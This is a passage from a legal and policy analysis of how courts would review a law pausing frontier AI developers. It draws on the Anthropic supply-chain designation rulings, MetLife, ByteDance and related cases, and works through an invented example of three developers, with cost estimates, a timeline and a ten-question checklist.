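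Lin also found the decision arbitrary and capricious. The government relied entirely on a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, after Hegseth had announced the result. The government mainly feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it could not access a model once the department had installed it, and the government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with future versions. Lin also noted that the official who wrote the memorandum had emailed Anthropic on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

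On 8 April, however, three appeals court judges refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the department obtains vital AI during an active military conflict. They agreed to speed up the case and heard argument on 19 May.

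On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. As MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through the way it trained Claude, so the department could reasonably worry that a defence system might not work as expected. The majority held that the department had given Anthropic due process by promptly providing its reasons and a chance to contest them. It rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions on AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries.

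Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after installation. This did not change the result in Washington, where the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Lin had treated the same concession as evidence that the government's stated reasons were not its real ones.

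Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the petition on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December 2026.

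Only the § 4713 designation is currently in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to keep treating it as binding, despite the permanent injunction in California. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's judgment, but no report of an appeal had been found by early December.

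These rulings bear on a pause only by analogy, because the government has more freedom to choose its own suppliers than to stop a company's work. But they suggest that a statute's wording could decide a case. The word "adversary" in § 3252 led Lin to look for hostile intent, while the majority in Washington read § 4713 as being about what a supplier could do, whatever its motives. Developer B may be dangerous without intending harm, so a pause law should state that intent is irrelevant.

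Lin also inferred pretext from the order of events, because the two public posts came before any written analysis. An official who announced a pause on social media and assembled the evidence over the weekend would invite the same inference. So would one who had recently argued with the developer in public, particularly if the developer had criticised the regulator. The decision would be easier to defend if the official who made it had taken no part in the dispute.

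A government that readily complies with an injunction may weaken its claim of danger. By August, the Defense Department had been under Judge Lin's injunction for five months, and she cited this when she refused to delay her final order by even a week. If a court suspended a pause and the official waited two months to respond, a judge could reasonably doubt that the danger was urgent. The official should have an emergency appeal ready before the first hearing.

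### What a court can order at the end

Collyer's order rescinded MetLife's designation at once, and the insurer remained undesignated throughout the government's appeal. The Council could have designated it again only by repeating the whole process.

Under many other laws, US judges can leave a flawed decision in force while the agency corrects it, as they did with the EPA's rule in *Michigan*. They consider how serious the error is and how much disruption cancelling the decision would cause. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that the Defense Department had violated due process when it listed Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, as a Chinese military company without giving it a proper chance to respond. The judges left the listing in place while the department corrected the procedure, as the court had done in earlier cases about Iranian opposition groups. Lin refused to leave the government's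 decision against Anthropic in force, because the errors concerned its substance and the government had not shown that cancelling it would cause harm.

In the United States, a pause with a flawed procedure might therefore stay in force while the official corrected the flaw, if the statute allowed this, but a pause without adequate evidence probably would not. A developer that won only on procedure might gain little, because it could remain halted for the rest of a 90-day order.

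EU law treats an annulled decision as though it had never existed. An appeal by the Commission would not normally keep the decision in force, so a developer could restart training unless the Commission persuaded the Court of Justice to suspend the judgment. The judges can also preserve the effects of a decision they annul, and this could last for the whole of a short pause. In Yassin Kadi's earlier case, in 2008, the Court of Justice annulled the freeze on his assets because of procedural faults, but kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that the authorities could correct them.

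A developer that won its case might still receive no money. Under EU law it could get damages only for a sufficiently serious breach, and an official's error of judgement may not be one. A US developer might claim that the pause took its property without compensation, but in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) the Supreme Court held that temporary bans on building around Lake Tahoe, lasting 32 months in all, did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. Because a developer may get little or no compensation afterwards, it has another reason to concentrate on interim relief.

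### The end of the MetLife appeal

The Obama administration appealed Collyer's ruling, but the Trump administration inherited the case. In April 2017 President Trump ordered the Treasury to review how the Council designated companies, and the appeals court put the case on hold that summer. The Treasury's report in November recommended that the Council weigh costs and assess how likely a company was to fail, which was much of what MetLife had argued. In January 2018 the two sides asked the court to dismiss the appeal. Dodd-Frank did not require the government to find that MetLife had become safer before dropping the appeal, and the Council's analysis went undefended.

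The Council ended its three other designations itself. Dodd-Frank requires it to reconsider each one at least once a year, and it can release a company by a two-thirds vote that includes the chair. It released GE Capital in June 2016, under President Obama, after the lender had sold much of its business, cut its assets by more than half and reduced its reliance on short-term funding. GE Capital's designation worked as its supporters hoped, because the company became less risky in order to be released.

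The later releases are harder to read that way. In September 2017 the Council released AIG by six votes to three. AIG had shrunk considerably since the financial crisis, but the dissenters were not persuaded that the danger had passed. The Council released Prudential in October 2018, although Prudential's total assets had grown since its designation. The Council relied largely on a fresh assessment of how Prudential's distress would affect others. A change of administration was not the only reason for either decision. By the end of 2018 no company remained designated under section 113.

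### A pause that officials stop defending

A pause would also depend on continued support from the officials in charge of it. An official might name three developers, win the first hearings, and then be replaced by someone who thought the pause was a mistake. The new official could drop an appeal, settle with one developer, or let the order expire. Under the FRONTIER Act, a pause could end because nobody signed a renewal.

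The law could instead keep an order in force until the official finds in writing that the danger has passed. Anyone ending the pause would then have to give reasons, and under the *Fox* rule those reasons would have to address any earlier findings they contradicted. But an official could also keep a company halted by doing nothing, and a judge considering proportionality or due process might object to that more strongly than to a short order with renewals. As a compromise, the law could require the official to decide publicly by a fixed date whether to renew or end the pause, and let a court order a decision if the date passes without one.

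Outsiders have little power to defend a US designation that the government has abandoned. In *Diamond v. Charles* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a doctor who had joined a lawsuit to defend an Illinois abortion law could not continue the appeal alone after the state gave up, because he lacked a sufficient stake of his own. Better Markets supported the Council's appeal in the MetLife case, but as a friend of the court it could not have kept the appeal going. A developer still bound by the pause might have a stronger claim if the government stopped defending the order binding a rival, because it would be losing ground to a competitor and could argue that the pause now treated similar companies differently.

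The EU gives a designation more protection in court. A member state can appeal against a General Court judgment even if it took no part in the case, so a government that favoured the pause could appeal even if the Commission chose not to. It could not stop the Commission from withdrawing the designation, but it could challenge the withdrawal.

A developer that expected a friendlier administration within months might prefer delays and interim relief to an early final judgment. The appeal in the MetLife case was still undecided when the administration changed, and companies named in a pause could hope their own cases would be too if officials kept renewing the order across an election. A statute could make delay less useful by sending every challenge to one court with a deadline for judgment, perhaps 60 days. The court would then rule while the officials who ordered the pause were probably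 still in office to defend it.

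## A worked example: naming three developers after one crosses a threshold

Suppose a legislature has passed a pause law and a regulator is using it for the first time. Everything in this example is invented except the court rulings and the dates and intervals taken from them.

On 1 March the regulator finds that developer A has crossed the threshold because its newest model can shut down a well-defended power network without human help. A stops training. The law also lets the regulator halt, for six months, any other developer with a "substantial chance" of reaching the same level within six months. The regulator's published guidance defines a "substantial chance" as at least one in three. The law also sets a figure of 10²⁶ computing operations in a single training run.

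| Developer (all figures invented) | Largest training run, as a multiple of the number | Months taken to match each of A's last four models | Business in the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.5 | 8, 6, 5, 5 | Head office and most customers |
| C | 0.9 | 14, 12, 11, 10 | Head office and one product |
| D | 1.8 | 7, 7, 6, 6 | A sales office and 0.5% of group revenue |

The number is only one piece of evidence under an open standard like Dodd-Frank's, but it shifts the burden to the developer under a presumption like the DMA's. The American rulings are the closer guide to laws with an open standard, and the European rulings to laws with a presumption.

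### B under an open standard: the weak draft

An official in a hurry might send B the reasons below. A US court would uphold or cancel the decision as a whole, but the judge would first disregard any sentence that lacked evidence or broke a rule, and then ask whether the rest supported the result.

| Sentence in the weak draft (invented) | Keep or strike |
|---|---|
| "A's model can shut down a well-defended power network." | Keep, as evidence about A. |
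| "B has 60,000 advanced chips and 1,200 researchers." | Keep, but it shows only that B is large (*MetLife*). |
| "B could build a similar model, which could cause serious harm." | Strike. The official gives no likelihood, date or scale (*MetLife*). |
| "Even a modest attack could spread and damage the whole economy." | Strike. The official does not explain how it would spread (*MetLife*). |
| "The regulator need not estimate how likely B is to reach A's level." | Strike. The guidance sets a one-in-three test, and the official has dropped it without saying so (*Fox*, *MetLife*). |
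| "B's safeguards make no difference, because a thief could remove them." | Strike. The danger has moved from release to theft, with no evidence about B's security (*MetLife*). |
| "The cost of a halt to B is irrelevant to public safety." | Strike (*Michigan*). |
| "In a test that ended yesterday, B's model came close to A's." | Strike, because B had no chance to answer it (*Ralls*). |
| "B must therefore stop training for six months." | Strike. The two surviving sentences do not support it. |

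The sentence about a modest attack closely resembles a claim the Council made in the MetLife case, that even fairly modest losses at individual firms could lead many of them to sell assets in ways that destabilised markets. Collyer rejected that claim as an assumption.

The sentence about yesterday's test is the most useful one in the draft, and the official could have kept it by sending B the results and waiting a few days for a reply. Government lawyers could not fix the rest of the draft by offering new reasons in court (*Chenery*).

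### B under an open standard: the sound draft

A sound decision needs more evidence about B and must explain each step. Its main part might read as follows, again with invented facts and figures.

> B matched A's last four models after eight, six, five and five months, and independent testers who examined B's unfinished model in February put it about five months behind A's. Four cases are few, and B has had to restart this training run once. We estimate a 50% to 70% chance that B will reach the dangerous level by the end of August, which meets the one-in-three test in our guidance. B plans no public release before October, and testers found its safeguards hard to defeat, so we base this order on the risk of theft, not release. In two of five attempts in January, our inspectors reached the system that stores B's models, and B has not finished the repairs. The inspectors knew the network in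 advance, so real thieves would succeed less often. If B reaches the dangerous level, we estimate a 10% to 20% chance that someone steals the model before power companies replace their vulnerable equipment, which they expect to do by mid-September. Thirteen of the 40 power companies we surveyed still use the equipment that A's model defeated. If thieves obtained B's model, we estimate a 20% to 30% chance that they would cause a blackout lasting several days across a large region. Based on the cost of past blackouts, we estimate the damage at $60 billion to $200 billion. A six-month halt would cost $700 million to $1.1 billion, made up of $350 million to $450 million for idle computers, $250 million to $450 million in delayed sales, and $100 million to $200 million in losses to customers and researchers. B says that a halt would drive away its security engineers and make theft more likely.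 The order exempts security work, and B's existing products will stay on sale and bring in enough to pay those engineers. We will review the order after 90 days.

The official can then calculate the expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by the chance that it happens. Each percentage below is the chance of one step if the step before it has happened, so the official can multiply them together.

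| Invented estimate | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| B reaches the dangerous level | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Thieves then obtain the model | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| They then cause a long blackout | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Chance that all three happen | 1% | 2.25% | 4.2% |
| Damage from the blackout | $60 billion | $130 billion | $200 billion |
| Expected loss | $0.6 billion | $2.9 billion | $8.4 billion |
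| Half of that, which the pause would avoid | $0.3 billion | $1.5 billion | $4.2 billion |

The official counts only half the expected loss as a benefit because a pause delays the danger without ending it. Some power companies will finish their repairs late, and B will resume training after the pause. The one-half figure is also an estimate, and the official would have to explain it.

On the middle estimates, the pause avoids about $1.5 billion of expected loss and costs at most $1.1 billion. On the lowest estimates, it avoids $300 million and costs at least $700 million, so it does more harm than good. The official should admit this in the decision and explain why the pause is still justified. Reasons include that every estimate would have to be at its lowest at once, and that the damage figures leave out deaths. The official can also point out that, if a blackout would cause $130 billion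 of damage, the pause covers its highest cost as long as the chance of the whole chain is at least 1.7%, which is within the estimated range.

B would probably attack the estimates of theft and blackout, which rest on five attempted break-ins and one survey. A judge would ask whether the official had explained how they got from two successes in five attempts to a 10% to 20% chance, and paragraph 2 contains at least part of that explanation. An official with no evidence for a percentage would do better to describe the danger in words and admit the gap, since agencies may act on weak data if they are open about it (*Prometheus*).

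### B under a presumption: the rebuttal

Under the other kind of law, B's largest run is 1.5 times the number, so the law presumes that B has a substantial chance of reaching A's level. B notifies the regulator on the day of the threshold finding and attaches its arguments.

| B's argument (invented) | The regulator's answer |
|---|---|
| Our model scores 22% below A's on public tests. | B sent scores only for the product it sells. It left out its unreleased model, which independent testers put five months behind A's. |
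| A failed experiment used a fifth of the computation, so our true figure is 1.2 times the number. | We checked B's records and accept the correction. B is still above the number. |
| Our progress has slowed on three kinds of task. | B's tests cover 12 kinds of task, and it does not explain why it chose these three. |
| Most of our customers also use other companies' models. | That says nothing about what B's model can do. |
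| We have only 200 customers. | Capability does not depend on the number of customers, and a thief needs none. |
| A halt would cost us up to $1.1 billion and help larger rivals. | This does not rebut the presumption. We consider it separately, under proportionality. |
| You never told us what evidence you would accept. | This is a complaint about the procedure and does not address the presumption. |

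The corrected computing figure is B's best point, and the official must not call it irrelevant, a mistake the Commission made with ByteDance's low turnover. But a figure of 1.2 does not by itself rebut the presumption. On turnover, the EU General Court reasoned that if a company could defeat the presumption by missing one of two alternative figures, the presumption would in effect require both. Similarly, if a company could defeat it by being only slightly over the threshold, the regulator would in practice be applying a higher threshold than the one in the law.

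If the official wrongly ignored the correction and the true figure was 1.2, the mistake would probably not change the outcome, so a court could uphold the decision. If the true figure was 0.95, the presumption would never have applied, and a court would set the decision aside.

B's choice of three tasks resembles ByteDance's figures on business activity, which covered only a small share of TikTok's business users. A company's own evidence can also help the regulator. ByteDance cited its advertising revenue per user to show that TikTok mattered little to businesses, but the judges thought the amount already looked high. If B's full results showed it closing the gap with A on the other nine kinds of task, they would support the presumption.

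ByteDance made a complaint much like B's last one. It said the Commission had dismissed TikTok's circumstances as irrelevant without explaining which would count, and that the rebuttal process was meant to catch companies designated by mistake. The judges set this aside with ByteDance's other general arguments. A regulator could still avoid the argument by publishing a list of useful evidence in advance.

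Finally, the official considers B's points together. A corrected figure of 1.2 and slower progress on three tasks do not call the presumption into question with a high degree of plausibility (*ByteDance*), so the official rejects the rebuttal without further inquiry. If B first presented a new analysis of all 12 tasks in court, it would probably be too late.

### C, just below the number

C's largest run was 0.9 times the number, so the presumption does not apply. The official might try to reach the number by counting computation that C shared with another of its models. If an earlier training phase had used 0.2 times the number, C's total would be 1.1 times the number. The rulings on Messenger and Zalando offer some support for that kind of counting, but only by analogy. If a court rejected it, the official would have no other basis for naming C.

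The official would do better to prove the case against C directly, if the law allows this for a developer below the threshold. The DMA is a partial model because it can reach a company that is not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be. A case against C would need a similar prediction. But the Commission found that ByteDance was already entrenched and did not rely on a prediction, so the judgment gives little guidance on how much evidence one needs.

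For C, the official would need test results for its unreleased model, the size and end date of its next training run, and evidence of how much it achieves with each unit of computation. The official would also need the same evidence on theft and blackouts as for B, because the law would not presume what that evidence must show.

On the invented facts, the proof fails for C. C took 10 months to match A's last model, and it has been closing the gap by a month or two each time. The official puts C's chance of reaching the dangerous level by the end of August at 10% to 20%, below the one-in-three test in the guidance. If the other middle estimates were the same as B's, halting C would avoid about $370 million of expected loss. C, which has only one product, would lose $400 million to $600 million from the halt.

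The official should therefore leave C out, record the reasons in case developer B sues (*Opera*), and look again when C's next training run ends. If testers then found C only five months behind A, the decision could change.

### D, a foreign group

D's largest run is 1.8 times the threshold, so the presumption applies. D first objects that its local business is tiny. It earns 0.5% of its revenue in the country, its local business would be worth about 1% of the group on its own, and an attempt to sell its AI assistant there failed (all invented). ByteDance similarly argued that TikTok's EU business would account for only a small part of the group's value and that some of its Asian businesses had failed in Europe. The EU General Court rejected both arguments. It accepted that worldwide value could reflect a company's financial capacity, which the Commission had linked to raising money and buying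 innovative companies. A court that reasoned this way would probably let the official count D's computers worldwide too.

D next claims that export controls keep it from getting advanced chips. D has to prove this, and a training run at 1.8 times the threshold makes the claim hard to believe.

D also says that its foreign laboratories are a separate business. The official should check that claim against what D has told others. MetLife's own filing with the Federal Reserve in 2000 undercut its argument about foreign insurance. Collyer noted that the financial subsidiaries listed there included a life insurer in Uruguay, an insurance agency in Indonesia and a reinsurer in Canada. If D had told its lenders that one research team builds models for the whole group, the official could quote that statement.

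D's strongest objection is that the country has no authority over laboratories abroad, and neither ruling resolves it. The regulator could probably forbid D from training models on local computers or selling new ones locally, but it could do little to stop a training run abroad. The regulator should therefore not claim the same benefit from naming D as from naming B. B will also cite D to argue that the pause is pointless, so the official should explain in the decision on B why halting B is worthwhile even if D continues.

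D would probably fail if it asked an EU court for interim relief because of lost local sales. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *CJEU*, a summary of the order refusing relief to ByteDance, indicates that a judge assessing financial harm may consider the characteristics of the group a company belongs to. Losing 0.5% of its revenue would not threaten D's survival.

### The calendar

The calendar below applies the real intervals from the two cases to the hypothetical 180-day pause. Day 0 is the day of the threshold finding, when the formal procedure also starts. Collyer's opinion gives the steps before the Council, and the court docket in *Notice of Appeal* (2016) confirms when MetLife sued. The ByteDance dates come from the EU General Court and the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *EU General Court ruling rejecting Bytedance (TikTok) application for an interim order*.

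| Step | 17-month procedure (MetLife) | 64-day procedure (ByteDance) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold finding and formal start | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Draft reasons | Day 415 | Day 23 |
| Hearing or meeting on the draft | Day 475 | Day 45 |
| Decision | Day 520 | Day 64 |
| Lawsuit | Day 546 | Day 136 |
| First court order on whether the designation stands or is suspended | Day 988 | Day 221 |
| Left at the decision, if the pause runs from the finding | Nothing; it ended 340 days earlier | 116 days |
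| Left at that court order, if the pause runs from the finding | Nothing; it ended 808 days earlier | Nothing; it ended 41 days earlier |
| Left at that court order, if the pause runs from the decision | Nothing; it ended 288 days earlier | 23 days |

B is about five months behind A, so it would probably reach the dangerous level around 150 days after the finding. Under the 17-month procedure, the regulator would name B about a year after that, so it could use this procedure only with a provisional order lasting almost three times as long as the 180-day pause. Under the 64-day procedure, the regulator would name B about 86 days before it reaches the dangerous level, though B could train freely until then. If the regulator could defend a three-week procedure, 159 days of the pause would be left when it named B.

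The 23 days assume that B would move at ByteDance's pace, but B would be in more of a hurry because it would have to stop at once. ByteDance's main duties were still 26 days away when the court refused it interim relief. If B sued and asked for interim relief on the day of the decision, and the judge took 81 days as in ByteDance's case, the order would come on day 145, with 99 days of the pause left.

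The regulator can help shorten that wait. According to the EU General Court, the Commission filed its answer to ByteDance's request after 22 days. A regulator with its evidence in order might answer in two or three days.

Final judgment would still come too late. ByteDance obtained the expedited procedure after submitting a shorter application that left out some of its arguments, and its case took 244 days. If B sued on the day of the decision and its case moved at the same speed, judgment would come 64 days after the pause had ended. B would therefore have to decide early whether to drop weaker arguments to get a faster judgment or to concentrate on interim relief.

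### Ten questions for judging a decision

These questions apply to any decision that names an AI developer, though the seventh matters only if the law uses a presumption.

| Question | Ruling that prompts it |
|---|---|
| 1. Would a judge reading the law independently agree that it covers this developer? | *Loper Bright* |
| 2. Did the official follow the published guidance, or admit and explain each departure? | *Fox*, *MetLife* |
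| 3. Is there evidence about this developer for every step from its next model to serious harm? | *MetLife* |
| 4. Did the official estimate the likelihood and size of the harm, at least roughly, and disclose weak data? | *MetLife*, *Prometheus* |
| 5. Did the official weigh the cost of the pause, including any way it could increase the danger? | *Michigan*, *MetLife* |
| 6. Did the developer have a chance to answer every main ground before the decision? | *ByteDance*, *Ralls* |
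| 7. Is the figure that triggers the presumption correct, and did the official answer the developer's arguments both one by one and together? | *ByteDance* |
| 8. Can the official explain why the order leaves out a similar developer? | *Opera* |
| 9. Did the official finish the reasons before announcing the result? | *Chenery*, the California ruling for Anthropic |
| 10. Could the regulator defend the order at a hearing within days, including against a claim that the developer's losses are irreparable? | *Winter*, the order refusing ByteDance interim relief |
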